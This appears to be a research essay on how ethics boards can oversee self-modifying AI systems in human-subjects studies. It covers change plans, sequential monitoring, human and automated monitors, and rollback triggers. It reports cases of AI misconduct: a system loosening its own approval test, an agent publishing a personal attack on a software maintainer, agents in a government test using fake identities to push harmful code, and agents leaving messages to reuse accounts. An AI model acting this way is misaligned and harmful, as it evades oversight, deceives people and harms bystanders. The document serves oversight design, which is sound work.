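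The automatic fallbacks didn't catch every fault. At one point another part of the system timed out before the schedules were ready and sent out blank ones. Clinical staff noticed on their dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled, and engineers fixed the fault the next business day. A separate engineering fault made the data of seven participants unusable, so nearly 9% of those enrolled took part without contributing to the main results.

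It was also hard to tell whether the algorithm had learned anything. It seemed to learn that prompts help on mornings after a week of poor brushing and fairly frequent prompts, when the person had not opened the app the day before. But when the researchers simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that situation, the same pattern appeared by chance. In some other situations, the apparent learning was unlikely to be due to chance. Trella and colleagues point out that researchers can validate such an algorithm only after the trial ends, so a board can't count on knowing during the study whether the changes are improvements.

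The trial also shows how good science can conflict with close supervision. Its designers wanted the algorithm to run without ad hoc human changes, because with such changes other scientists could not tell what treatment participants had received. An ethics board would usually want people to step in. The fallbacks largely resolve this conflict, because the researchers decided before the trial what would happen when something failed. That was feasible because the worst the algorithm could do was send too many or too few reminders about brushing.

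### Why a conversation is harder to limit

Oralytics chose only whether to send a prompt, whereas the wellbeing chatbot can write almost anything. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^50 = 10^200 possible sequences of 50 words. Most are nonsense, but nobody could list all the sensible ones and mark which are acceptable.

Some limits on conversation are easy to enforce. Software can cap the length of a session, add a counselor's number to every reply or block the names of drugs. The limits that matter most depend on what a reply means, such as not encouraging someone to depend on the chatbot. The team needs a person or another AI model to judge each reply against those limits, and such judges make mistakes, as the detectors of exploitative replies did in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

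Testing a sample of replies isn't enough to show that a version of the system is safe. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is harmful. A test of 300 replies would find no harmful ones about 74% of the time, and the version would pass. If 200 participants then received 20 replies a day each, they would get about four harmful replies a day between them. A larger test would help, but only with the kinds of message that its designers had thought of.

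Harm can also build up over many conversations in which each reply is acceptable. Telling a lonely participant "I'm always here for you" may be kind once, but harmful if the system says it every time the participant mentions a friend. Testing single replies will miss this. Simulating three months of conversation for every nightly version would be expensive, and the simulated participants might not resemble real people.

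The most practical response is to let the chatbot learn only where reviewers can check the limits. It could learn which of several approved exercises to offer, and when, as Oralytics learned when to send a prompt. Its instructions for open conversation would stay fixed. Those instructions could still produce a bad reply, but ratings could not gradually make them worse. This would prevent the chatbot from learning to converse better, which may be what some researchers want to study. In those studies, a change plan offers weaker protection, and the board should treat the limits as targets that the team tests for, without assuming that every version will meet them.

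### When the system can rewrite its limits

A change plan also depends on the test staying the same. Let θₜ be the version in use on night t, c the new version that the system proposes, and g the approved test. The plan amounts to this rule:

θₜ₊₁ = c if c passes g; otherwise θₜ₊₁ = θₜ

If the January version passed the test g and nobody alters g, every later version that participants use has also passed it, whether there are 60 or 6,000. The board can approve all of these versions at once because it has approved the test.

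The guarantee fails if the system can rewrite the test g. Version 20 might pass the original test but contain a looser one. Version 21 would then have to pass only the looser test, and the log would still record a pass. This could happen without the system intending to escape, because a looser test lets more changes through and some of those will earn better ratings. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated its detector in a similar way.

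The team should therefore run the test on a separate computer that the chatbot can't write to, and store the limits, the test conversations and the version log there. The team can also give the board a cryptographic hash of the test software, a short code computed from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone edits the file. A reviewer can then confirm in seconds that last night's test was the approved one.

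If a system can't alter the test, a board could even let it rewrite the way it searches for improvements, as the agents in *Hyperagents* did. But the board would then know little about what kinds of versions to expect and would depend almost entirely on the test. Keeping the test separate also prevents only tampering, so a system can still learn to do harm in ways the test doesn't detect, as the booking assistant did when a filter stopped it from lying.

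### What it costs to freeze the system

Instead of using a change plan, researchers can lock the chatbot for the whole study. This makes approval, consent and testing much simpler, and other researchers can find out exactly what participants used. However, participants lose any benefit they would have gained from the chatbot's learning.

Suppose the chatbot helps 50% of participants in January, and nightly learning would raise this steadily to 60% by the end of the year. The average over the year would be 55%, a gain of 5 percentage points. The table compares this with slower arrangements, assuming the chatbot learns just as well from monthly batches.

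| Arrangement | New versions in a year | Average gain over the January version |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen for the whole study | 0 | 0 points |
| Monthly updates, each held back a month for testing | 10 | 3.8 points |
| Monthly updates, released at once | 11 | 4.6 points |
| Nightly updates | 364 | 5 points |

Monthly updates with a full month of testing keep about three quarters of the benefit, and reviewers have 10 versions to examine instead of 364. The example also favors nightly learning by assuming that the chatbot really improves. If higher ratings reflect flattery, freezing the chatbot protects participants and they lose nothing.

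Freezing the system also limits what a study can show. A company that plans to sell a chatbot that learns would find out little about the learning from a frozen study like IDx-DR's, and its customers would be the first to use the learning version. If researchers want to understand the learning, a small study with a strict change plan is safer than a full release with no study. The team could also reduce the risk by giving the learning version to only some participants.

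A frozen system may still need repairs. During a year-long study, someone may discover a security hole or a kind of message that reliably produces a dangerous reply. The Common Rule's exception for immediate hazards would allow a quick repair, so even a frozen system needs a short change plan that specifies who may make repairs, how they will test them, and how soon they must tell the board.

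## Monitoring a study while the system changes

A change plan limits how the wellbeing chatbot may change, but someone still has to monitor its effects on participants as it does. Ethics boards can learn of problems during a study in several ways, most of which take weeks or months.

### The pace of ordinary oversight

US rules rely mainly on investigators to report changes and problems themselves. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) requires boards to have written procedures for prompt reporting of proposed changes, and of unanticipated problems that put participants or others at risk. It doesn't define "prompt" in days, so universities set their own deadlines.

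Michigan State University requires investigators to get approval for every change to a non-exempt study, "no matter how minor", before they use it. The University of Illinois' *Review of Amendments to Research Studies* gives investigators up to 30 days to apply for an amendment after a sponsor or collaborator sends them a change, and they can't use the change in the meantime. But an update from a language model's supplier may already be in use when the team hears of it. If investigators change a study to remove an immediate hazard, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* calls for a report within five business days for a study of an experimental device and 14 for any other study.

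New information about risk can also stop recruitment. In a letter about cancer trials, HHS wrote that when such information requires a new consent form, investigators can't enroll anyone until the board approves the revision. This protects people who haven't joined yet, but not participants who are already using the system.

Most minimal-risk studies approved since January 21, 2019 don't need yearly continuing review, according to the University of Oregon's *Continuing Review Changes*. Investigators must still report problems and proposed changes, as Michigan State University notes. A board can keep the yearly review if it records why. The University of Hawaii's *Final Revisions to the Common Rule* gives FDA regulation as one possible reason, and a self-modifying system seems at least as good a reason. Guidance from OHRP (2022), the federal office that oversees these rules, lists what a board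 should consider in a continuing review, including risks, monitoring, the consent process and the study's progress.

A data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) is an independent group, usually of doctors and statisticians, that examines a trial's results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping it. It can compare treatment groups while the investigators stay blind to the results, so it can notice a harm that would look like bad luck in any one patient. The Common Rule doesn't mention DSMBs.

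| Tool | What starts it | Usual pace | Nightly versions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | An investigator proposes a change | Approval before use | None, if every version waits |
| Report of an emergency change | An immediate hazard | 5 or 14 business days at Wisconsin | About 7 or 20 |
| Report of an unanticipated problem | Somebody notices unexpected harm | "Prompt" | Depends on when somebody notices |
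| DSMB meeting | The calendar, or a serious event | Often every few months | About 90 in a quarter |
| Continuing review | The calendar | Yearly or more often, if at all | Up to 365 |

A DSMB that looks at quarterly totals would be combining data from about 90 versions of the chatbot. Suppose one participant a day normally becomes seriously distressed, and a run of bad versions triples this for five days. The quarterly total would rise from 90 cases to 100, which could easily be chance. The DSMB would be more likely to notice the problem if it saw figures broken down by date and version.

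Boards must also decide which studies need someone other than the investigators to confirm that nothing material has changed since the last review, and they may send an outsider to observe the research. Both powers are well suited to studies of a changing system. For the chatbot, an independent engineer could compare the version log with the approved plan every week.

### What a month's delay costs

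Suppose the study has grown to 1,000 sessions a day, and one session in 1,000 normally involves serious distress. If an update raised the rate to three in 1,000, a review 30 days later would find about 60 extra cases.

Repeated checks, such as daily ones, cause false alarms in these studies, as they do in adaptive drug trials. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that a conventional confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note that a person who checks the p-value continuously and never stops is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

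A sequential test avoids the problem by measuring how much each day's count favors one explanation over another. If cases arise independently, the daily count X follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of X cases at an average rate of λ a day is e^(−λ) λ^X / X!. Dividing the probability at λ = 3 by the probability at λ = 1 gives

3^X · e^(−2)

The logarithm of this ratio is the day's score:

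X ln 3 − 2

The team adds up the daily scores and sounds an alarm when the total reaches ln 100, or about 4.6. At that point the counts are 100 times more probable if distress has tripled than if it hasn't changed. Four days might look like this:

| Day after the update | Cases | Day's score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.30 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.39 | 3.89 |
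| 4 | 3 | 1.30 | 5.18 (alarm) |

At the tripled rate, the total rises by an average of 3 ln 3 − 2, or about 1.3, a day, so the alarm goes off after roughly four days. By then, about 8 extra cases have occurred instead of 60.

To limit false alarms, the team starts with a hypothetical $1 and multiplies it each day by 3^X · e^(−2), where X is the day's number of cases. If the true rate is still one case a day, the average multiplier is e^(−2) · e^2 = 1, so this is a fair bet. By Ville's inequality, a fortune that starts at $1 and grows only through fair or unfavorable bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100. If the team raises an alarm only when the fortune reaches $100, it can check every day for years and stop whenever it likes, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

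In a smaller study, the alarm comes later. If the 200 participants each had one session a day, the team would still need about 8 extra cases, but those cases would take about 20 days to accumulate. The guarantee also depends on the cases being independent. One person in crisis may have five distressing sessions in a week, so the team should count newly distressed people instead of sessions.

The team also needs to know the normal rate, but earlier trials offer little help. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of chatbots for depression and anxiety, found that trials reported adverse events inconsistently and often not at all. The team could estimate the rate by running a locked version for the first month and counting cases. Even then, 30 cases in 30,000 sessions would be compatible with a true rate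 between about 0.7 and 1.4 per 1,000 sessions.

A more serious weakness is that the test can miss smaller increases. The total tends to rise only if there are more than about 1.8 cases a day. If an update raised the rate from 1 to 1.5 cases a day, it would cause about 180 extra cases in a year, but the test would have at most about a 21% chance of ever sounding an alarm. A second test tuned to smaller increases would help, but it would take much longer.

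### Judging the process that produces versions

The four-day calculation assumes that the harmful version stays in use. If the chatbot rewrites its instructions every night, each version lasts one day. A team that restarted the test each morning would need seven cases in one day to reach ln 100. A version that tripled the rate of distress would produce that many only about 3% of the time.

The team can instead carry the total over from one version to the next. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because each day's bet is fair or unfavorable as long as that day's version keeps the rate at or below one in 1,000. But the test now applies to the nightly procedure that produces the versions. An alarm means this procedure has probably been releasing harmful versions. It doesn't show which ones, so replacing only last night's version would not be enough, and the team should pause the learning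 until it understands what went wrong.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, worked out a test of this kind for classifiers that keep adjusting themselves in use. If p_k is the model in use at step k and R_k(p_k) is its expected error at that step, the test tracks the average

R̄_t = (1/t) · [R_1(p_1) + R_2(p_2) + … + R_t(p_t)]

and raises an alarm when a cautious low estimate of this average exceeds a cautious high estimate of the original model's error, plus a tolerance. The researchers make no assumption about how the model changes, which is exactly what a board would want.

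However, an average over the whole study is slow to reflect late trouble. If the chatbot caused one case a day for 90 days and then three a day, the average would take another 30 days to reach 1.5. The running total of scores has a similar problem. After 100 normal days it would be about −90, and a tripled rate would take about 73 days to raise it to the alarm level. A common solution is to reset the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. The team then loses the 1% lifetime guarantee and has to accept occasional false alarms, on average at least 100 days apart. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a quick response when the chatbot changes every night.

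Neither form of the test works well when a procedure goes wrong only occasionally. If every fifth version tripled the rate of distress and the other four were normal, there would be about 146 extra cases in a year, but the test's running total would fall more often than it rose.

The biggest practical difficulty is establishing the true outcome of each session. Schirmer and colleagues also developed a test that doesn't need these outcomes and uses the model's own uncertainty instead. It works as long as uncertainty still separates the model's mistakes from its correct answers, so it would fail for a chatbot that had become confidently wrong.

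### Staff who read every message

The trial of Therabot, Dartmouth's therapy chatbot, is the best-known example of close human supervision. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports that the trial enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that 106 of them got Therabot and 104 went on a waiting list. Trained staff read every reply after Therabot sent it and contacted the participant if it needed correcting.

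Participants sent an average of 260 messages each. Staff had to step in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from Therabot, such as medical advice. After four weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points on the waiting list.

These results came from Therabot working under human supervision, and the chatbot might do worse without it. The supervisors also checked replies after participants had received them. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants trusted Therabot about as much as they would a mental health professional, so some may have believed or acted on a bad reply before anyone corrected it.

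If Therabot sent one reply per message, staff read roughly 27,000 replies and corrected about one in 2,000. At half a minute each, that is about 225 hours of reading, which a research team can manage, but a larger study could require far more. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 157 exchanges over seven sessions, or about 22 a session, in a pilot of a different wellness chatbot. At that rate, 1,000 sessions a day would produce 22,000 replies a day and keep about 23 people reading full time. Each reader would come across a reply that needed correcting about once every two days, and people find it hard to stay alert for something so rare.

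*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review, describes Therabot's human supervision as the most rigorous and notes that most other studies reported none while the chatbot was in use. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, staff checked the conversations for anything alarming two or three times a week. That is reasonable for a fixed smoking-cessation chatbot, and the university's review board treated the study as exempt. But if a chatbot were rewritten every night, three or four versions could come and go between checks.

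Reading everything also doesn't help if the readers are looking for the wrong thing. In the Zurich study, researchers read every comment and still let the invented identities through. Readers who judge one reply at a time will also have trouble noticing dependence that grows over several weeks. The team could assign each reader the same participants throughout the study and have the reader reread a full week of conversation in one sitting.

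### Automatic monitors

Software can check every message at once, so many teams use it to decide which conversations a person should see. Graupensperger's team, who work for the company that makes the chatbot in their study, tested their software on 125 adults for two weeks each. When a classifier found signs in a transcript that a participant might harm themselves or others, or be in danger from someone else, it alerted a clinician, who had two hours to read the transcript and decide whether to call.

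The classifier flagged 10 participants, and none needed a call. Some who set off the self-harm alert were worried about a relative's death or described fears during a panic attack. The developers had deliberately made the classifier sensitive, and ten unnecessary alerts are acceptable in a study of this size. But they had also excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, so the pilot offers almost no evidence of whether the monitor would catch a real crisis. Even if none of the 125 participants was in acute danger, the rate of such danger among similar people could still be as high as 2.4%.

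*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot of group therapy with a chatbot, had automatic flags and therapists on hand, and no alert went off. This may mean that everyone was safe or that the monitor missed something. A study team can learn more by adding simulated crisis conversations to the monitor's queue. If the monitor flags 45 out of 50, it probably catches most crises of that kind, but it may still miss kinds that nobody thought to simulate.

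The classifier in Graupensperger's pilot checked participants' messages for signs of danger. A monitor like this could miss a chatbot that calmly gives bad advice to someone who is pleased to get it. The wellbeing study would need a second monitor for the chatbot's replies, and that monitor may make the same mistakes as the chatbot. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor generally misses 5% of harmful replies. If its mistakes are independent of the chatbot's, it will miss one harmful reply in every 20,000 replies. If both are built on similar language models and the monitor misses half of the chatbot's harmful replies, it will miss one in every 2,000, ten times as many.

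Shared errors can also make the sequential test miss a rise in harm. If an update triples the number of cases of serious distress but also changes the conversations so that the monitor recognizes only a third of those cases, the daily count stays at one and the test's total keeps falling. Using a monitor from a different supplier may reduce the shared errors, but the only real way to check for missed cases is to have people read a random sample of the conversations that the monitor did not flag.

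### Pausing and going back

A warning is of little use if the chatbot keeps learning while people decide what to do. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes how two trials, Oralytics (the toothbrushing trial) and MiWaves, prepared for this. In MiWaves, an algorithm that updated daily decided when to send prompts to 122 young adults who wanted to use less cannabis or were at least willing to try the app. Each participant took part for 30 days.

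The researchers sorted possible problems by severity before the trials began. A red problem harms participants' experience or makes the data useless, for example when someone gets far too many prompts. A yellow problem stops the algorithm from learning or personalizing properly. Both kinds trigger an automatic email to the developers. A green problem is only recorded, so that statisticians can allow for it later. Where possible, a fallback turned a red problem into a yellow one.

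The monitors caught computers running out of memory, database timeouts and failed connections. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that such failures can spread "rapidly and silently" without monitoring. Some red problems were impossible to catch early, such as a participant getting too many prompts in a week, which nobody can detect until most of the week has passed. All of these faults involved software not doing what its designers intended, whereas a chatbot that flatters people because they reward flattery is working as designed and produces no error message.

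The wellbeing chatbot therefore needs triggers based on what happens to participants as well as on technical faults. A draft might look like this:

| What happens | Automatic response | What people do next |
|---|---|---|
| The running total reaches ln 20 | Learning pauses and the current version stays in use | Read the conversations behind the count |
| The running total reaches ln 100 | The chatbot returns to an earlier version | Look for the cause, and tell the board and participants |
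| The monitor or the version log stops working | Learning pauses | Repair it and check what it missed |
| A change appears that the plan doesn't allow | The chatbot returns to the last permitted version | Tell the board within a day |

The lower threshold has up to a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, which is acceptable because a pause burdens participants very little. In the four-day example, learning would have paused on day 3.

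The best version to restore is probably the one in use when the running total was last at its lowest, because the harm most likely began then. In the example, this is the version from before the update. Last night's version is probably one of the harmful ones. However, the version log records only changes to the team's own files. If the supplier altered the model on the same day as the update, the harm could continue even after the team restores the old instructions.

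### An interim review model for trials with children

Ethics boards could build some of these triggers into their own rules. The most detailed proposal comes from Wong and Hsu, whose thresholds for renewed consent were discussed earlier. Their model for AI trials with children has five parts: scheduled reviews, set responses to deviations, renewed consent, continuous staff training, and records that an auditor can check.

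They divide trials into three levels of risk. A trial that uses a continuously learning algorithm without established safety data counts as high risk. The review board would review it every three or six months, visit the site, require real-time performance monitoring and set up a data and safety monitoring board or similar group. Moderate-risk trials would be reviewed once or twice a year, and low-risk trials once a year. A review board needs to know at the start which kind of study it has. Huang notes that Emory's application form already has an item on whether the model keeps learning during the evaluation.

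Between reviews, certain events would call for action within a fixed time:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A change to the model that the board did not approve in advance | Notice within 24 hours, and a return to the old version if the change was unauthorized |
| Sensitivity or specificity more than 10% below the baseline | Expedited review within 7 days |
| A gap in performance of more than 5% between groups of participants | Expedited review, using quarterly figures |
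| Unauthorized access to data | Notice within 24 hours |

This is a clear improvement on an annual review. Quarterly meetings are still about 90 nightly versions apart, so monitoring would depend mostly on the events in the table. The 24-hour rule for unapproved changes is the most useful, because a computer can check it by comparing the version log with the plan.

The percentage thresholds suit a diagnostic tool better than a chatbot. If serious distress triples from one session in 1,000 to three, the share of sessions without it falls from 99.9% to 99.7%, which is too small a change to cross a 10% threshold. The thresholds are also too sensitive for small groups. Suppose a speech therapy app makes one judgment about each of 50 boys and 50 girls and is 80% accurate for both. Chance alone would produce an accuracy gap of more than five percentage points about half the time. A board that adopts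 these thresholds should at least ask how often each would be crossed in a study where nothing is wrong.

Wong and Hsu expect smaller boards to struggle with the extra work. They suggest that these boards start with the fixed triggers, share experts with other institutions and reserve the full model for high-risk trials.

### Auditing one version in an evening

Counting cases means waiting for participants to come to harm. An auditor can instead test the chatbot directly for weaknesses, and good auditors use early results to choose later tests. If the chatbot handles an angry message badly, they send ten more angry messages. This makes ordinary statistics unreliable, because the auditor chose the cases that looked worst.

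Zhou and colleagues solved this with the same betting argument as in the sequential test. The hypothesis under test is that the system succeeds at least a share q of the time in every type of case that makes up at least a minimum share of its use. After each test, the auditor multiplies the running result by

p(Y; q − δ) / p(Y; q)

where Y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, p(Y; r) is the probability of Y when the success rate is r, and δ is how far below q the auditor suspects the rate to be. The auditor may choose the next case in light of all the earlier ones and stop at any time. The chance of wrongly rejecting a sound system by reaching 100 is still at most 1%.

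Suppose the chatbot should pass 90% of conversations, and the auditor suspects that it passes only 60% of those with angry people. Each failure multiplies the result by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and each pass multiplies it by 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3. After five failures and five passes, the result is 4⁵ × (2/3)⁵, or about 135, so ten conversations are enough to reject the version. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a firm conclusion in their experiments with as few as 20 cases. An auditor could therefore test a version on the evening the system produces it, before any participant uses it.

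Passing such an audit means much less than failing it. A pass supports the conclusion that this auditor's strategy would not have found a serious weakness, and Zhou and colleagues warn against calling a system robust after a weak audit. Calling it robust requires a strategy that would eventually find any existing weakness, and a large enough number of tests. The method also ignores types of case below the minimum share. If that share is 1% and people in acute crisis account for 0.3% of conversations, the chatbot could fail all of them and still satisfy the hypothesis. The auditor would have to test crisis conversations as a separate population.

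### Harms that appear late or go unreported

Some harms develop too slowly for a nightly or weekly check to catch. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, people's view of a new chatbot took until the third week to shift. If the chatbot had been rewritten every night, a participant would have used about 21 versions by then, and nobody could tell which of them had caused the shift.

Monitors have to use earlier signs instead. Hwang's team listed several familiar from addiction research: the activity dominates a person's thinking, the person needs more and more of it, and they feel bad when it stops. The chatbot team could ask about these every week, along with how often participants see their friends. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* recommends sequential methods for monitoring when the true outcome arrives late, but its own evaluation used simple thresholds, so there is less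 evidence of how well the stronger sequential methods work in practice. Keeping a randomly chosen group on the January version would also help, because a slow harm caused by the learning should appear as a growing difference between the groups.

Participants may fail to report a harm because they are ashamed of it, enjoy what is causing it, or don't connect it with the chatbot. Someone who doesn't work on the chatbot and interviews them once a month might hear things that never appear in the chat transcripts.

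Harm is easiest to miss in participants who drop out. About a quarter of the participants in Hwang's four-week study did not finish it. If an update upset some participants so much that they left, the daily count of distress could fall just when the chatbot had become more harmful, because those participants would have no more sessions. The team should therefore treat a sudden rise in dropouts as a warning in itself and telephone anyone who has been silent for a week.

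## People affected without being enrolled

The team running the wellbeing study has a list of the people it needs to watch. But an AI agent that can post, send messages and open accounts on the internet may also affect people who never enrolled and aren't named in any protocol. In 2026 this happened to the maintainers of two software projects, once through a private individual's "social experiment" and once through a government safety test.

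### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python, and helps decide which code changes to accept. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes as clearly AI-generated. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked him by name.

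The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days later. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the operator's statement, which describes very little supervision. The agent scheduled its own work, looked for projects to improve, and kept a blog about its activity that the operator could read instead of getting messages. When it reported other people's comments, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

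The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Nobody can check this, because the operator is anonymous and has released no activity logs. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. The main evidence for autonomy is speed. The code request, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have.

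It's less clear whether the agent had edited its own instructions. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that stores an agent's personality in a text file called the "soul" document. The file included instructions for the agent to update it as it learned who it was, and to tell the user about any change. It also contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and the operator could not say when either had appeared or changed. Spelling mistakes suggest that a person wrote some of the file, while other lines read like AI text. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several lines and the agent added others. The agent published a nearly identical copy of the file, but this proves little, because the operator could also post to the agent's blog.

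A saved history of the file would probably have shown whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines. Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy makes no difference to the rest of us, since personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. An ethics board would still need to know who wrote the lines. If the operator wrote them, a reviewer could have objected before the agent started. If the agent added them, that review would have found nothing wrong, and the board would have needed to limit self-editing.

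The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* describes how the operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between AI companies so that none could see everything the agent was doing. Neither measure protected anyone the agent might write about.

The harm also spread beyond the original post. As Shambaugh recounts, the news site Ars Technica covered the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. The agent's apology did not undo this harm, and the attack stayed online afterward.

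### A safety test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models, partly to find dangerous abilities before the public gets access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The testers gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. They ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

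In ten UK AISI test runs, nine using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an agent acted against real people or organizations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but said that some attempts came close to succeeding.

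On July 28, three days after the behavior began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. They noticed it through general network security, since nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. The testers also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. Some runs contained a setup error that made the challenge look impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without the error.

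One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A system can gain lasting memory this way, on a website outside the files that researchers log. A protocol that calls such a system locked would be wrong, and a reviewer who checked only those files would miss the mistake.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with a simulated internet to find out whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the test. They restarted the model from a summary of its work just before it submitted the harmful code, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

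Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four additions to answer more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm.

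The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although a person who uses such assistants would have the same file. A model's sensible answers about bystanders therefore give an ethics board only weak evidence of how it will treat them during a long task. An instruction to leave outsiders alone is worth including, but the team can't rely on the model to follow it.

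### Whether a bystander is a human subject

Whether a bystander is a human subject under the Common Rule depends on whether the researchers collect information about that person. Two people could therefore receive the same message from the same agent but have different legal statuses.

| Person affected | What the researchers want to learn | Human subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Participant in the wellbeing study | How the chatbot affects its users | Yes |
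| Partner whom the participant describes to the chatbot | How the chatbot affects its users | Possibly, if the team uses identifiable private information about the partner |
| Maintainer who receives code from an agent | Whether the agent can write working code | Probably not |
| Maintainer who receives code from an agent | How maintainers respond to AI contributors | Yes |
| Stranger to whom an agent writes on its own initiative | Whether the agent can finish its task | Probably not, unless the team goes on to study the reply |

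MJ Rathbun's operator was a private individual, so the federal rule on human subjects did not apply. Even if a university had run the agent with a federal grant, Shambaugh would probably not have been a human subject, because the stated aim was to find out what the agent could do. The maintainer in AISI's test would probably have been excluded for the same reason, since AISI was measuring its models.

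The *Belmont Report* recognizes that research can affect participants' families and society at large, although it normally gives special weight to the participants themselves. The Common Rule's criteria for approval mention only risks to subjects. But investigators must report unanticipated problems that involve risks to subjects "or others", so a board may not have to consider bystanders until something has gone wrong. Investigators may change a study without waiting for approval only when subjects face an immediate hazard. Still, the rule doesn't prevent an investigator from switching the agent off if that is needed to protect a bystander.

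The rule doesn't forbid a board from considering bystanders earlier. The exclusion of long-range effects doesn't apply, because an attack on a maintainer in the second week is an effect of the study itself. A board could reasonably allow less risk to bystanders than to participants, who have agreed to the risk and may get something in return.

A very strict limit would rule out harmless work, though. Maintainers already receive a lot of AI-generated code, so one more poor submission adds little to a volunteer's workload. But if researchers sent 1,000 submissions and each took ten minutes to review, volunteers would spend about 167 unpaid hours on them. False accusations and fake identities are different because even one can injure someone.

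### Why nobody could ask them first

Medical researchers often know which bystanders are at risk. If a vaccine contains a live virus that participants might pass on, the people they live with are the most exposed, and the team can warn them or ask for their agreement. An agent on the open internet, however, chooses its contacts as it works. Shambaugh became a target because of a decision he made after the agent had started, so even researchers with a complete list of matplotlib's maintainers could not have known which of them it would attack.

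Researchers can't ask everyone who might be affected when that means anyone with an account on a public website. The agent could ask for consent before each conversation, but asking already involves contacting the person without consent. The request would also be worthless if the agent made it under an invented identity. A review board can't solve this with a waiver, because it can waive consent only for people who count as subjects. Bystanders have no right under the rule even to an explanation afterwards.

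Self-modification makes it even harder to say who is at risk. Suppose that the agent MJ Rathbun added the instruction "Don't stand down" to its own file. Before the edit, a reviewer might have worried mainly about maintainers wasting time on bad code. After the edit, anyone who rejected the agent's work was at greater risk, though no person had decided to increase that risk.

### When an agent does the recruiting

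An agent can also turn bystanders into research subjects. If a university team asks an agent to find out why programmers reject AI-written code, the agent might read old discussions, but it might also send 300 maintainers a list of questions. The team would then be doing human subjects research on the ordinary reading of the Common Rule, even though nobody wrote a protocol and no board saw the questions.

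The rule assigns duties to institutions and investigators and doesn't mention AI agents. The sensible reading is that the people who set the agent's goal and gave it an email account are the investigators, and its messages are theirs. Otherwise a team could avoid review by leaving the recruiting to software. Some surveys would qualify for an exemption, but the team would need the exemption decision before the agent wrote to anyone.

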